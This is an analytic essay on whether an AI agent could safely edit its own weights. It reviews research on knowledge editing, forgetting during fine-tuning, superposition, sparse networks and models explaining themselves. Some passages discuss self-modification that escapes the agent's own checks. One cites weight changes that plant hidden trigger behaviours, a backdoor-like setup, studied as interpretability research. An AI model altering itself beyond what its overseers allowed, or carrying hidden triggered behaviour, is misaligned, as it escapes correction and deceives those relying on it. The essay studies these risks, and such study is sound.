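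A harmful self-edit happens in stages. The agent chooses a change to its weights, the change disturbs other functions that use those weights, the agent's checks miss the disturbance, and the agent keeps running in its altered form. The choice of change is likely to differ between today's editors and a superintelligence, because today's editors rely on rough statistics and a superintelligence might know far more. The checks are likely to differ too. The disturbance is the stage most likely to be the same, provided the agent is also a network trained by gradient descent, because how far a given change spreads depends on the network and not on the editor's skill.

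A researcher who compared only how entangled a present-day model and a superintelligence are could misjudge the risk. Mice process aflatoxin faster than rats do in the first phase, yet they avoid the cancer it causes in rats because a later stage disposes of the poison. Similarly, a superintelligence could be as entangled as a present-day model, or more so, and come to little harm because it caught its bad edits and reversed them.

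Researchers have no sample of superintelligence to study the way biologists had human cells. They can instead use larger models, which may show a trend, and mathematical results that hold for every network of a certain type, but neither is as good a substitute as human cells.

Even a successful comparison could show only that self-editing sometimes has side effects, not how often. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009), a review of Steel's book, sets out the theorem behind Steel's method. Suppose that a factor promotes an effect in the model system, and that the mechanisms linking them do not work against each other. Then the factor also promotes the effect in the target population, as long as some members, perhaps only one in a million, have the mechanism in unblocked form. Russo also objects that different mechanisms can produce the same statistical pattern. This applies to self-editing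 too, since a drop in a model's test scores looks the same whether ignorance or entanglement caused it.

Steel also discusses interventions that change the system a researcher has described. In a Malaysian village, an irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year, and at first both landowners and labourers gained. But the first crop now had to be brought in quickly, so landowners began renting harvesting machines. Wages fell, and landowners no longer had a reason to offer the feasts and bonuses they had once used to secure workers. The project would therefore have made even an accurate earlier description of the village out of date.

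Weight edits can also have this effect. The toy network has curvatures of 100 and 1 before the edit, but a large enough edit would change them. An agent that started with a perfect map of its weights would therefore have to update parts of the map as it made edits, though perhaps this would be little extra work for a superintelligence.

### Whether larger models are harder to damage

If robustness to modification changed steadily with scale, the trend might offer some guide to a system that nobody can test. The best-known evidence from weight editing is encouraging. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion weights, up to a hundred times each. When edited with the ROME method, the larger models lost their general abilities more slowly. They concluded that larger models suffer fewer side effects.

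The results support a narrower claim. With MEMIT and the related method PMET, model size made no apparent difference to robustness. The Pythia models also had little ability to lose, since in the MEMIT runs they scored about 25 to 28 percent on a four-option general knowledge test, where guessing gets 25 percent, and no more than about 5 percent on arithmetic word problems. Size was not the only factor in robustness either, as Llama-2-7B declined more slowly under MEMIT if it had already been trained to follow instructions.

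Models also grow more capable by training on more text, and the evidence on this is less comforting. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its initial training (pretraining), and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, versions trained on more text performed better. Afterward, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) did about 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. It did about as well as one trained on half as much text.

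Springer and colleagues then trained much smaller models of their own and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. An editor with no knowledge of the network would make roughly random changes, so this experiment measures how much harm such an editor would do.

They also analysed a simplified network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. When it learns a feature of strength σ, its loss after the noise changes by about

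2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. The σ² is what the feature contributes. The other term is the extra harm that noise can do once the feature is there. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but a feature of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. A long enough training run therefore ends by adding weak features that cost more under noise than they bring. An editor who could steer around those features would not have to pay.

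OLMo-7B showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be less susceptible to the effect, or this one may not have been trained on enough text to show it, since it was trained on about a seventh as many tokens per weight.

Later work suggests that much of the fragility comes from how developers train models, usually shrinking the step size towards the end of pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) followed two models whose step size stayed constant for most of the run. The models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the steps began to shrink, then rose sharply. They also fine-tuned one of the models, SmolLM-3B, and found that forgetting jumped at the same point. They conclude that the shrinking steps, and not the amount of text alone, drive the effect, though they say their evidence doesn't strictly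 prove causation. The amount of text probably matters too, because every model in Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments finished with a step size of zero, and those trained on more text were still more fragile.

Watts and colleagues tried to reduce this fragility with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks at each step for a small change to the weights that would make the loss worse, then trains the model to do well even with that change. In models with 60 million weights, this cut forgetting after fine-tuning on computer code by 80 percent. Applied only to the last stage of pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, it cut forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31 percent, though the model was slightly worse before fine-tuning (42.9 against 43.2 on the standard tests). It did not help when they fine-tuned the same model on music. So two networks with the same design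 and nearly the same ability can differ considerably in how much ability they lose when modified.

### Model size and forgetting in fine-tuning

Researchers have studied fine-tuning across model sizes more often than weight editing, and their results conflict. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that larger models consistently forget less. *CapTrack* (2026) measures many abilities across several model families and reports no consistent relationship with size, except for a few abilities, such as citing sources, where smaller models lose more. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their supervised fine-tuning on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and got the same trade-off between learning and forgetting each time. They list an older study by Luo and colleagues among works suggesting that forgetting diminishes with size, while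 *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists the same study as showing that forgetting gets worse.

The training method explains some of the disagreement. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained four models from the Qwen 2.5 family on a thousand examples of each of five tasks, such as writing headlines. They first used a standard method that trains small additions to the weights, then added two safeguards: mixing in ordinary web text and penalizing departures from the original model's predictions. The table gives average scores on six tests of general ability.

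| Weights (billions) | Score before training | Points lost, ordinary method | Points lost, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 48.13 | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 58.37 | 14.4 | −0.7 |
| 7 | 66.22 | 17.1 | −0.1 |
| 14 | 68.31 | 20.9 | 0.0 |

With the ordinary method, the largest model lost the most and ended up below the untrained smallest one. With the safeguards, the losses nearly disappeared at every size. The increase in losses with model size may be partly an artefact, because Riemer and colleagues chose the step size in trials on the 3-billion model and used it for all four. The safeguards also reduced the average gain on the new tasks from 2.5 points to 1.5. A weaker penalty kept the whole gain, but the average loss was 2.8 points.

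Entanglement could produce a trade-off like that, but so could a method that still has room to improve. In early 2024, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* concluded that, with conventional fine-tuning, neither stopping early nor training fewer weights could avoid forgetting for a given amount of learning. By November 2026, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* had reported that well-chosen settings let a 14-billion-parameter model learn about as much as before with little or no forgetting, though badly chosen settings still did severe damage at that size.

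Method and size can even stand in for each other. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits a formula to the loss on old data after fine-tuning, in which the main term for forgetting is

A Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of new training text, and p is the share of old pretraining data mixed into it. The other letters are constants fitted for each subject area. Forgetting rises with D and falls with N. Because 1 + Bp multiplies N, mixing in old data reduces forgetting just as using a larger model would.

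### How far the trends reach

These studies cover a narrow range of model sizes and amounts of training text. The largest Pythia model that Li and colleagues edited has 75 times as many weights as the smallest, and the Qwen models in the table span a factor of about nine. The decline in OLMo-1B appeared between 2.3 and 3 trillion training tokens, an increase of less than a third. None of these models comes close to the best human experts across fields. Nobody knows how many weights or how much text a superintelligence would need, or whether it would be this kind of network.

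Extending the lines anyway gives implausible results. In the table, each doubling in size adds about 3.6 points of forgetting under the ordinary method. At that rate, a model a thousand times larger than the biggest one would lose about 57 points. With the safeguards, the line is flat, and the same model would lose nothing. Which forecast applies depends entirely on the method the agent would use. Premise 3 covers that question, which can't be settled from a trend in model size.

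The experiments on scale also leave out the variable that matters most for premise 2, the editor's ability. In all of them, the modified network got larger while the people and formulas choosing the modification stayed much the same. A self-modifier is both the network and the editor, so an agent with more complicated weights would also have more ability to understand them.

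## How much of the damage is built into learned networks

An editor who knew exactly what every weight in a network did, and could change any of them precisely, would cause no damage through ignorance or crude methods, but might still cause some because of entanglement. The argument that even a superintelligence would face entanglement starts from how networks store what they learn.

### More features than dimensions

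At any point inside a language model, its current state is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The length of this list is called the model's width. Researchers treat the list as a position in a space with that many dimensions, and a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in that space. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a good language model has to keep track of more features than that.

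Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions, as directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a very small network. As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the set-up, the network receives M features, squeezes them into N numbers, with N smaller than M, and tries to recover the originals:

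x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f is the list of features, x is the compressed list, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The grid WᵀW shows how much each feature leaks into the recovered value of every other. If many features are active at once, the leaks spoil the result, and the network does better to keep only the most important features. If each feature is rarely active, the leaks seldom matter, so the network stores far more than N features in nearly perpendicular directions. The offsets can also remove small leaks completely. For example, if one feature leaks 0.02 into another whose offset is −0.05, ReLU turns the sum into zero.

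Superposition seems to be part of what makes large models perform well. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained similar toy networks while controlling how much superposition developed. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition made smaller errors. When superposition was strong, the error fell in inverse proportion to the width. They then examined four families of real language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. These models' directions for word fragments overlapped about as much as expected from the toy networks, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell with width at nearly the expected rate. These measurements cover only the directions for word fragments, and an edit would mostly affect other features. Still, they suggest that ruling out superposition would make models perform worse. Liu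 and colleagues propose encouraging it so that smaller models can match larger ones.

### What one edit does to an unrelated fact

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A ROME edit changes the output for every other key in proportion to that key's overlap with the edited one. One edit therefore changes the output for an unrelated key by about 1.6 percent of the edit's size, ignoring ROME's adjustment for common text patterns.

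A cleverer arrangement of the directions would hardly help. Liu and colleagues cite a result from 1974 which shows that, among ν directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to 1.53 percent, barely below the typical overlap of random directions. Even that is only possible up to about 8.4 million directions, after which some pairs have to overlap more.

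A shift of 1.6 percent would usually go unnoticed, but shifts accumulate. If the edits are independent, their effects on a given key point in different directions and partly cancel, so the total shift after K edits is about √K/64 times the size of a full edit. The total reaches the size of a full edit after 4,096 edits, or after only 64 if the effects all point the same way.

| Width | Typical overlap | Edits until the noise equals one edit, if independent | The same, if all push one way |
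|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.6% | 4,096 | 64 |
| 65,536 | 0.4% | 65,536 | 256 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

A wider network can tolerate more edits. This would help a very large agent, but such an agent would probably also have more features that edits could disturb.

An edit affects similar facts much more than unrelated ones, because networks represent similar things with similar patterns. Suppose the key for the Space Needle combines ten equally strong features, such as "tower" and "tourist attraction". The key for a landmark that shares six of them overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.6 and so receives nearly forty times as much of the correction as an unrelated key.

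Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B on each of two test sets. The model's score fell from 89.5 to 69.0 percent on the set that uses closely related subjects to check for damage, but stayed at about 32 percent on the set that asks about facts outside the edit's scope.

Editing several facts about one subject together is harder still, because they share nearly the whole key. Changing the Space Needle's city, architect and height requires a single value that produces all three answers. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) found that the average room for error in such a solution in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from about 10.2 for isolated facts to 1.7 for facts edited jointly.

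Entanglement is also uneven across a network. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traced some capabilities to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Disabling the heads tied to a capability selectively removed it. For abilities like these, the model of random overlapping directions overestimates the damage from editing.

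### Protecting chosen facts

An editor who knows which keys matter can try to avoid them. *AlphaEdit* (2024) applied this idea to knowledge editing by way of the null space, the set of directions at right angles to every protected key. The method builds a grid P that erases everything outside the null space, and passes each proposed change Δ through it:

W′ = W + ΔP

For a protected key k₀, Pk₀ is zero, so W′k₀ equals Wk₀ however large Δ is. The protection is exact.

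But each protected key leaves fewer directions available for edits. In three dimensions, protecting (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) leaves only the third direction. An editor can still change the output for the key (0.6, 0, 0.8) through its last number. For the key (0.995, 0, 0.1), the last number is so small that the editor has to make a much stronger change, and the unprotected key (0, 0, 1) would then receive ten times the intended correction. The editor cannot change the output for the key (0.6, 0.8, 0) at all, because its last number is zero.

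Once the protected keys span the whole space, this is true of every other key. The reason is simple. Each remaining key is then a mixture of protected ones, such as k₃ = 0.5k₁ + 0.5k₂, and the output of a grid of weights for a mixture is the same mixture of its outputs:

W′k₃ = 0.5W′k₁ + 0.5W′k₂

If the outputs for k₁ and k₂ stay the same, so does the output for k₃. Even a superintelligent editor can't avoid this if it changes only the numbers in that grid. A network in superposition has more keys than dimensions, so preserving the outputs for all the keys other than the one being edited would generally rule out any edit.

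In practice, AlphaEdit protects only a sample of keys and treats rarely used directions as open. Suresh and Hariharan tested how many edits the method can sustain by making 10,000 edits to each of four models. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. After 2,000 edits, the success rate was at least 97 percent in every model. After 5,000, it was 48 or 49 percent in all four, about what chance would produce. They suggest that the edits may have used up the null space. *MetaKE* (2026) also treats this kind of protection as dependent on enough useful directions staying open.

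GPT-J, one of the four models, doesn't fit that explanation well. Its success rate climbed back to 97.8 percent after 10,000 edits, but if the space were full, further edits should not free any of it. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. The limit follows from algebra, but their experiment is weak evidence that present-day editing has reached it.

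### Guo's edit budget

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) tries to estimate how many edits a network can take. Guo's model is a single grid of weights with width d that stores n facts as keys and values. It stores more facts than it has dimensions, so the ratio α = n/d is greater than 1. The model assumes linear superposition, in which the grid's outputs add up and different keys typically overlap by about c/√d, where c is a constant close to 1.

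Suppose an edit gives one fact exactly its new value, which Guo calls perfect generalisation. Guo's theorem states that the other facts then shift, on average, by at least

(c/√d) × (size of the edit) × (1 − 1/α)

Perfect generalisation and perfect locality therefore can't both hold, even for a single edit. The last factor is the share of interference left after the editor corrects for the overlaps as well as possible. Guo puts α at about 2.1 for Llama-2 7B, which makes the factor 0.52. So in this model an editor with complete knowledge of the keys could remove only about half of the interference.

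The edit budget is the number of edits before these shifts add up to more than some tolerance τ:

K\* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

where η is the average size of an edit. For Llama-2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.1, the budget is about 13 edits. A network four times as wide would have twice the budget.

Guo's tests with ROME fit this prediction fairly well. Llama-2 7B kept 99.1 percent of a set of trivia facts after one edit, 90.8 percent after ten and 58.1 percent after fifty. Across four models, including the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the number of edits each could take was within about 6 percent of the predicted number.

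But 13 is much too low as a general ceiling, because the formula adds up the shifts as if they all pushed the same way. In Guo's own proof, their variance grows in proportion to the number of edits, which implies that they partly cancel. Using that variance with the same constants gives a budget of about 85, which grows in proportion to the width instead of its square root. The formula's budget also depends on the chosen tolerance, rising from 6 to 19 as the tolerance goes from 0.05 to 0.15.

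Other methods have also gone far past the limit. MEMIT lasted for 500 edits and *FisherEdit* for 1,000 without a collapse. Guo allows a higher limit for methods that spread their edits over several layers, but even with all 32 layers of Llama-2 7B, it would be only about 410 edits.

Guo replies that methods which survive many more edits don't meet one of the theorem's conditions. Some keep new facts in an external memory, and others edit in a basis where the features are already separate. *CRISP* (2025), a method for removing unwanted knowledge, similarly uses a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activity into cleaner features and changes only the relevant ones. Guo's reply is reasonable for those methods, but MEMIT and AlphaEdit write their changes into ordinary weights. They may last longer partly because the keys in a real model are longer than its width, which leaves more room than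 Guo's square grid does. AlphaEdit's damage to closely related facts could also count as exceeding Guo's strict tolerance. The impossibility result looks sound for the network it describes, but the figure of 13 seems to apply mostly to ROME.

Real networks are also not linear, and an editor who may add to the network can exploit this. Let the editor add one neuron that computes

max(0, k\*·k − 0.9)

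where k\* is the edited key and all keys have length 1. For k\* itself the result is 0.1, which the next weights can scale up into whatever correction is needed. For any key that overlaps with k\* by less than 0.9, the result is exactly zero. The edit then disturbs none of them, however many other facts the network holds. It costs one neuron per edit, and it is narrow, since a rewording of the question that produced an overlap of only 0.85 would still get the old answer. Guo lists the effect of nonlinear interactions on the edit budget as an open problem.

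### How hard the search could be

Even if most changes cause interference, some setting of the weights might do everything the editor wants, but it could be hard to find. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) studied this problem in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* for continual learning, where a system must learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones.

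Each task has a set of weight settings that perform it well enough, and the system needs a setting that belongs to all of these sets. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b. Its old task works when a + b is between 0.9 and 1.1, and its new task works when a − b is between −0.1 and 0.1. Setting both weights to 0.5 satisfies both conditions. If a third task needs a to be above 0.9, no setting satisfies all three, so any editor would have to sacrifice adequate performance on at least one task.

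Knoblauch and colleagues prove that a system guaranteed to find one setting that works for all the tasks in any possible sequence must solve an NP-hard problem, if the sets of settings that work for each task can have complicated enough shapes. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a practical amount of time, and most computer scientists think none exists. They also prove that, under mild conditions, such a system needs perfect memory. It has to keep track of every distinct kind of solution that the earlier tasks allow, because a later task could rule out all but one.

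This NP-hardness result concerns the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is also NP-hard, yet software solves instances with thousands of cities. A self-modifier would need a method that works for its own network, not for every conceivable sequence of tasks, and it could choose which edits to attempt and accept a tiny loss somewhere. The hardness also depends on the shape of the sets of acceptable settings. Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a linear model whose acceptable settings satisfy a list of linear inequalities, but computers can efficiently check whether two such lists have a common solution by linear programming.

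Knoblauch and colleagues use the memory result to explain why replaying old examples tends to prevent forgetting better than penalizing changes to the weights does. An agent with plenty of storage could keep its old training data and replay it.

### Changes that ought to spread

Some of an edit's effects on other facts are desirable, although all of them have counted as damage so far. For example, a model that learns that the Space Needle is in Paris should also change its answers about which country the tower is in and which currency visitors need. Cohen and colleagues (2024) called such consequences ripple effects. An edit with perfect locality in the strictest sense would prevent them, so the model would say that the tower is in Paris but that visitors need US dollars.

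An ideal edit would change everything that follows from the new fact and nothing else. Today's edits spread according to the overlap between keys, which is only loosely related to those consequences. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that no single rank-one edit can serve both directions of a question, and that an editor needs one edit for each. This fits the one-way behaviour of ROME's edits. Overlap also explains how AlphaEdit could disturb unrelated answers and still miss most of the consequences of a new fact.

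Edits that carry over better to reworded prompts usually change more unrelated answers too. The editing method in *KLOD* (2026) has a setting for how probable the new answer must become. Raising it from 0.85 to 1 increased the score for carrying the edit over to reworded prompts from 47.4 to 62.4 percent, but lowered the locality score, which measures how well unrelated answers are preserved, from 44.8 to 19.5 percent.

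Some of this trade-off would remain with any editing method, because shared weights are also how a network applies what it has learned to new cases. If every fact had its own weights, an edit would change only its target, but the network would be a lookup table that could answer only the questions its training text had already answered. An agent that finds a better way to add numbers wants the improvement to carry over to both its accounting and its physics, but any mistake in the new method will also carry over.

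An agent can limit this kind of spread if it knows where the change should stop applying. Suppose the same weights make it cautious in chess and in surgery, and it wants to be bolder only in chess. It could add a condition that separates the two, but this takes some extra weights, and the agent has to decide where the boundary lies. In a situation it did not think of, such as a robot playing chess next to a patient, it would be bold or cautious by accident.

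### Networks with less entanglement

Other kinds of entanglement may come from how developers train networks today. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* by comparing very small networks. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour, so researchers can also display what each neuron does as a picture.

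Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues converted these into ordinary layered networks without changing what they computed. They then used gradient descent to train other networks to produce the same pictures.

The bred and trained networks produced matching pictures but were organised differently inside. The bred networks had largely separate, reusable parts, while the trained ones had what Kumar and colleagues call fractured entangled representations. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that those pieces interfere with unrelated ones. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. When the researchers varied the weights,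 the bred networks were much better at changing one meaningful aspect of the picture at a time.

A tidy layered network drew the same picture, so the task did not force the networks to be messy. But drawing one picture is a tiny task compared with modelling language, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesize that their finding extends to large models. They also don't claim that gradient descent always produces messy networks. Fracture would cause a different problem for an editor than overlapping directions do. If a network has one set of weights for addition in physics and another for addition in accounting, correcting the first will leave the second unchanged.

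Overlap seems to come largely from compression. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Most of the neurons they examined then responded to something recognizable, such as loud sounds. To test this, they had another model describe what a neuron responds to and use the description to predict when it would be active. The predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for an ordinary network with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. When they compressed a layer of the sparse network into a smaller, ordinary one, each new neuron mixed about 150 of the old ones.

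Keeping the neurons separate requires wider layers. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. The difference in width from an ordinary network was larger, as an ordinary network with the same loss had only an eighth as many neurons per layer.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went further by training models on Python code with most of the connections, or weights, forced to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of a model, called a circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with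 the same loss. A circuit could do its task with everything else in the model held at average values, and deleting it badly damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing quotations needs only nine connections, but its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so changing them could still disturb something else. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several neurons that also did other jobs, though much less than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful. Their experiments are about explaining models, so they give only indirect evidence that weight edits would cause fewer side effects.

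Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and consider them unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, which is far from true of ordinary models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes the extra computation as substantial and says that it is hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

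### What an ideal editor would still face

Fracture looks like a product of current training methods, as does the part of the fragility that developers can reduce by changing pretraining. The evidence doesn't suggest that a very capable agent must have either, although one trained with today's methods would.

Networks use superposition mainly because it is efficient. An agent with a thousand times more computation than it needed could avoid most superposition, but it could also use that computation to become more capable. It would probably keep a good deal of superposition for the same reason that today's models have it. Each edit would then cause a small amount of interference, and less in a wider network. The agent could avoid the interference for any one fact by adding a neuron.

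Only the sharing of concepts seems inherent to learning, and it isn't unique to neural networks. The source code of a seed AI would have it too, since changing a routine for addition affects every part of the program that calls it. Shared concepts are also the easiest kind of entanglement to foresee. An editor who knows that accounting and physics use the same weights for addition knows what changing those weights will affect and can decide whether to do it. Editors today mostly don't know which functions share which weights, so much of the current harm from entanglement also depends on their ignorance.

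## Whether a superintelligence would understand its own weights

People who expect a superintelligence to foresee and avoid the damage from its own edits often say it would understand itself. "Understand itself" can refer to three abilities, which differ a lot in difficulty.

Description is the ability to say what a part of the network does. A researcher who finds that a certain neuron responds to loud sounds has described that neuron. Prediction is the ability to say what a particular change would do, including its effects on behaviour it wasn't meant to alter. Design is the ability to find a change that produces a wanted behaviour and has no other effects.

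Let B(θ) stand for what a network with weights θ would do on every possible input. The agent predicts the effect of a change Δ by working out B(θ + Δ), and it designs a change by finding a Δ for which B(θ + Δ) equals the behaviour it wants, B\*. Design is usually harder. For example, meteorologists can forecast a hurricane's path days ahead, but they can't work out how to redirect it.

Self-modification stays risky unless an agent can design edits that do no hidden damage. An agent can't tell from a description of a neuron what will happen if the neuron is changed. Prediction is more useful, because an agent that foresees damage can refuse the edit, but if its tools are too crude, it may end up refusing every edit it can think of. Small errors in prediction also add up. Suppose one in ten of the edits an agent considers would do hidden damage, and the agent catches 99 percent of those. Among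 1,000 edits, 100 are harmful, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

### Learning to predict edits

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to gain control over their own weights eventually. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of their book's online companion, they write that today's AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They think that as AIs get smarter, they might learn to understand and edit those weights, work out how to build a more comprehensible AI, or find some other way. This forecast doesn't show that the weights can be understood, but their wider argument requires only that AIs become able to change themselves somehow.

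Some optimists support their view by comparing the problem to protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and for decades nobody could reliably predict the shape from the order of the molecules. The AI system AlphaFold learned to do it from proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured. These optimists argue that an AI could similarly learn to predict what a weight edit will do from a large collection of past edits and their results, and might then go on to build new circuits directly.

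An agent could at least collect examples quickly, because it could edit a copy of a small network and test it within minutes, while measuring one protein's shape can take months of laboratory work. But each protein has only one shape, or a few, to predict, whereas an edit can change the network's answer to any prompt. An edit is also more like a mutation in an existing protein than like a new protein. A mutation may hardly alter the overall shape and still stop the protein from working, and a predictor that does well on average could miss that kind of change.

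Sceptics reply that nobody can know which way to move the weights without running the network on real examples and scoring the results. On this view, an AI could not simply foresee the right edit, because without those runs it would have no source of gradient information.

The reply is correct about exact gradients, but it doesn't rule out much, because an agent that has its own weights can run them. Suppose m is some score it can compute, such as the loss on a set of arithmetic problems. For a small edit Δ,

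m(θ + Δ) ≈ m(θ) + ∇m·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

∇m is the gradient of m, and H is a table of curvatures with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, more than any agent would want to store. But to judge one proposed edit Δ, the agent needs only the single number ΔᵀHΔ, which a standard shortcut computes without writing out the table, using about as much compute as a few training steps.

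Today's engineers can already predict how a small edit will change a chosen score, using little compute. Choosing the scores is the difficult part. An agent that computes only its loss on arithmetic, chemistry and chess won't learn whether the edit has made it more willing to deceive. The formula behind these predictions also fails for large edits, so the agent would have to run the changed network and look at the results.

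A more practical doubt about the protein-folding route is that learning to predict the effects of edits might take far more computation than just training in the wanted behaviour. Fine-tuning already finds changes that produce such behaviour, and machine-learning researchers have often found that more training works better than carefully designing how a system works inside. That may be a good reason for an agent to fine-tune itself when it wants to write better headlines, but it is a weaker reason when the agent cares about what else will change.

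### Whether an AI can read a mind like its own

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that an AI might find an AI mind easier to interpret than a human would, because both AIs might "think" in the same language.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". They replaced some of its internal activity with activity recorded from a matching sentence about Rome, and noted whether the answer changed and to what. They then fine-tuned two models, a copy of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the outcome. In another task, the models had to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if somebody removed a hint from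 the question. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

| Prediction about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing internal activity | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Being the same model helped, but training helped far more. Without training, Qwen3-8B knew less about itself than a trained outsider did.

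A model's similarity to the one it was explaining also mattered more than its size. In a third task, models described what triggers a given pattern of activity in Llama-3.1-8B, and another program used each description to guess when the pattern would be active. The guesses correlated with the real activity at 0.50 when Llama-3.1-8B explained itself, 0.49 when the closely related Llama-3-8B explained it, 0.34 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.21 for Qwen3-8B. Self-explanation also needed less training data. With 0.8 percent of the examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, depending on the measure, compared with 24 to 66 percent for Qwen3-8B.

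These results support the idea of a shared language, at least among small models. They also suggest that a self-modifier might have to keep retraining its explainer. If an explainer works well because its internal activity resembles the target's, it may work less well as the agent edits itself into something different. The training that taught the models in this study to explain also changed their weights, so they were already explaining earlier versions of themselves.

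The first task involves prediction, but only of the effects of temporary changes to activity, and the best model still got more than a third of the answers wrong. An agent could find the right answer by making the replacement and running the network, as Li and colleagues did to get the correct answers for training. A learned explainer would be useful mainly for narrowing down which of a huge number of possible changes to try.

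### Describing a change in the weights

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer to the self-modifier's problem by asking models how fine-tuning had changed them. They made 4,760 small changes to a model's weights, each giving it a hidden tendency to bring up one topic. With one such change, the model brought up basketball whenever a message began with a code starting with 432, and otherwise answered normally. They used 4,660 of the changes to train an adapter, an add-on to the weights that makes a changed model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They tested it on the remaining 100.

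The adapter worked very well on those. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for closeness to the truth, and they averaged 4.76 for the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3. Asking the changed model directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and trying to draw the topic out with 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter still worked when an invisible character replaced the numerical code, a substitution it had never seen in training. In a separate experiment, an adapter trained on news stories recovered the headline behind a set of 100 stories with an average score of 4.22.

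But neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the news adapter 1.22 on topics, little or no better than asking the model without an adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small and uniform training set and think more varied examples would help. This would seriously limit an agent looking for side effects, because it wouldn't know in advance what kind of change to look for.

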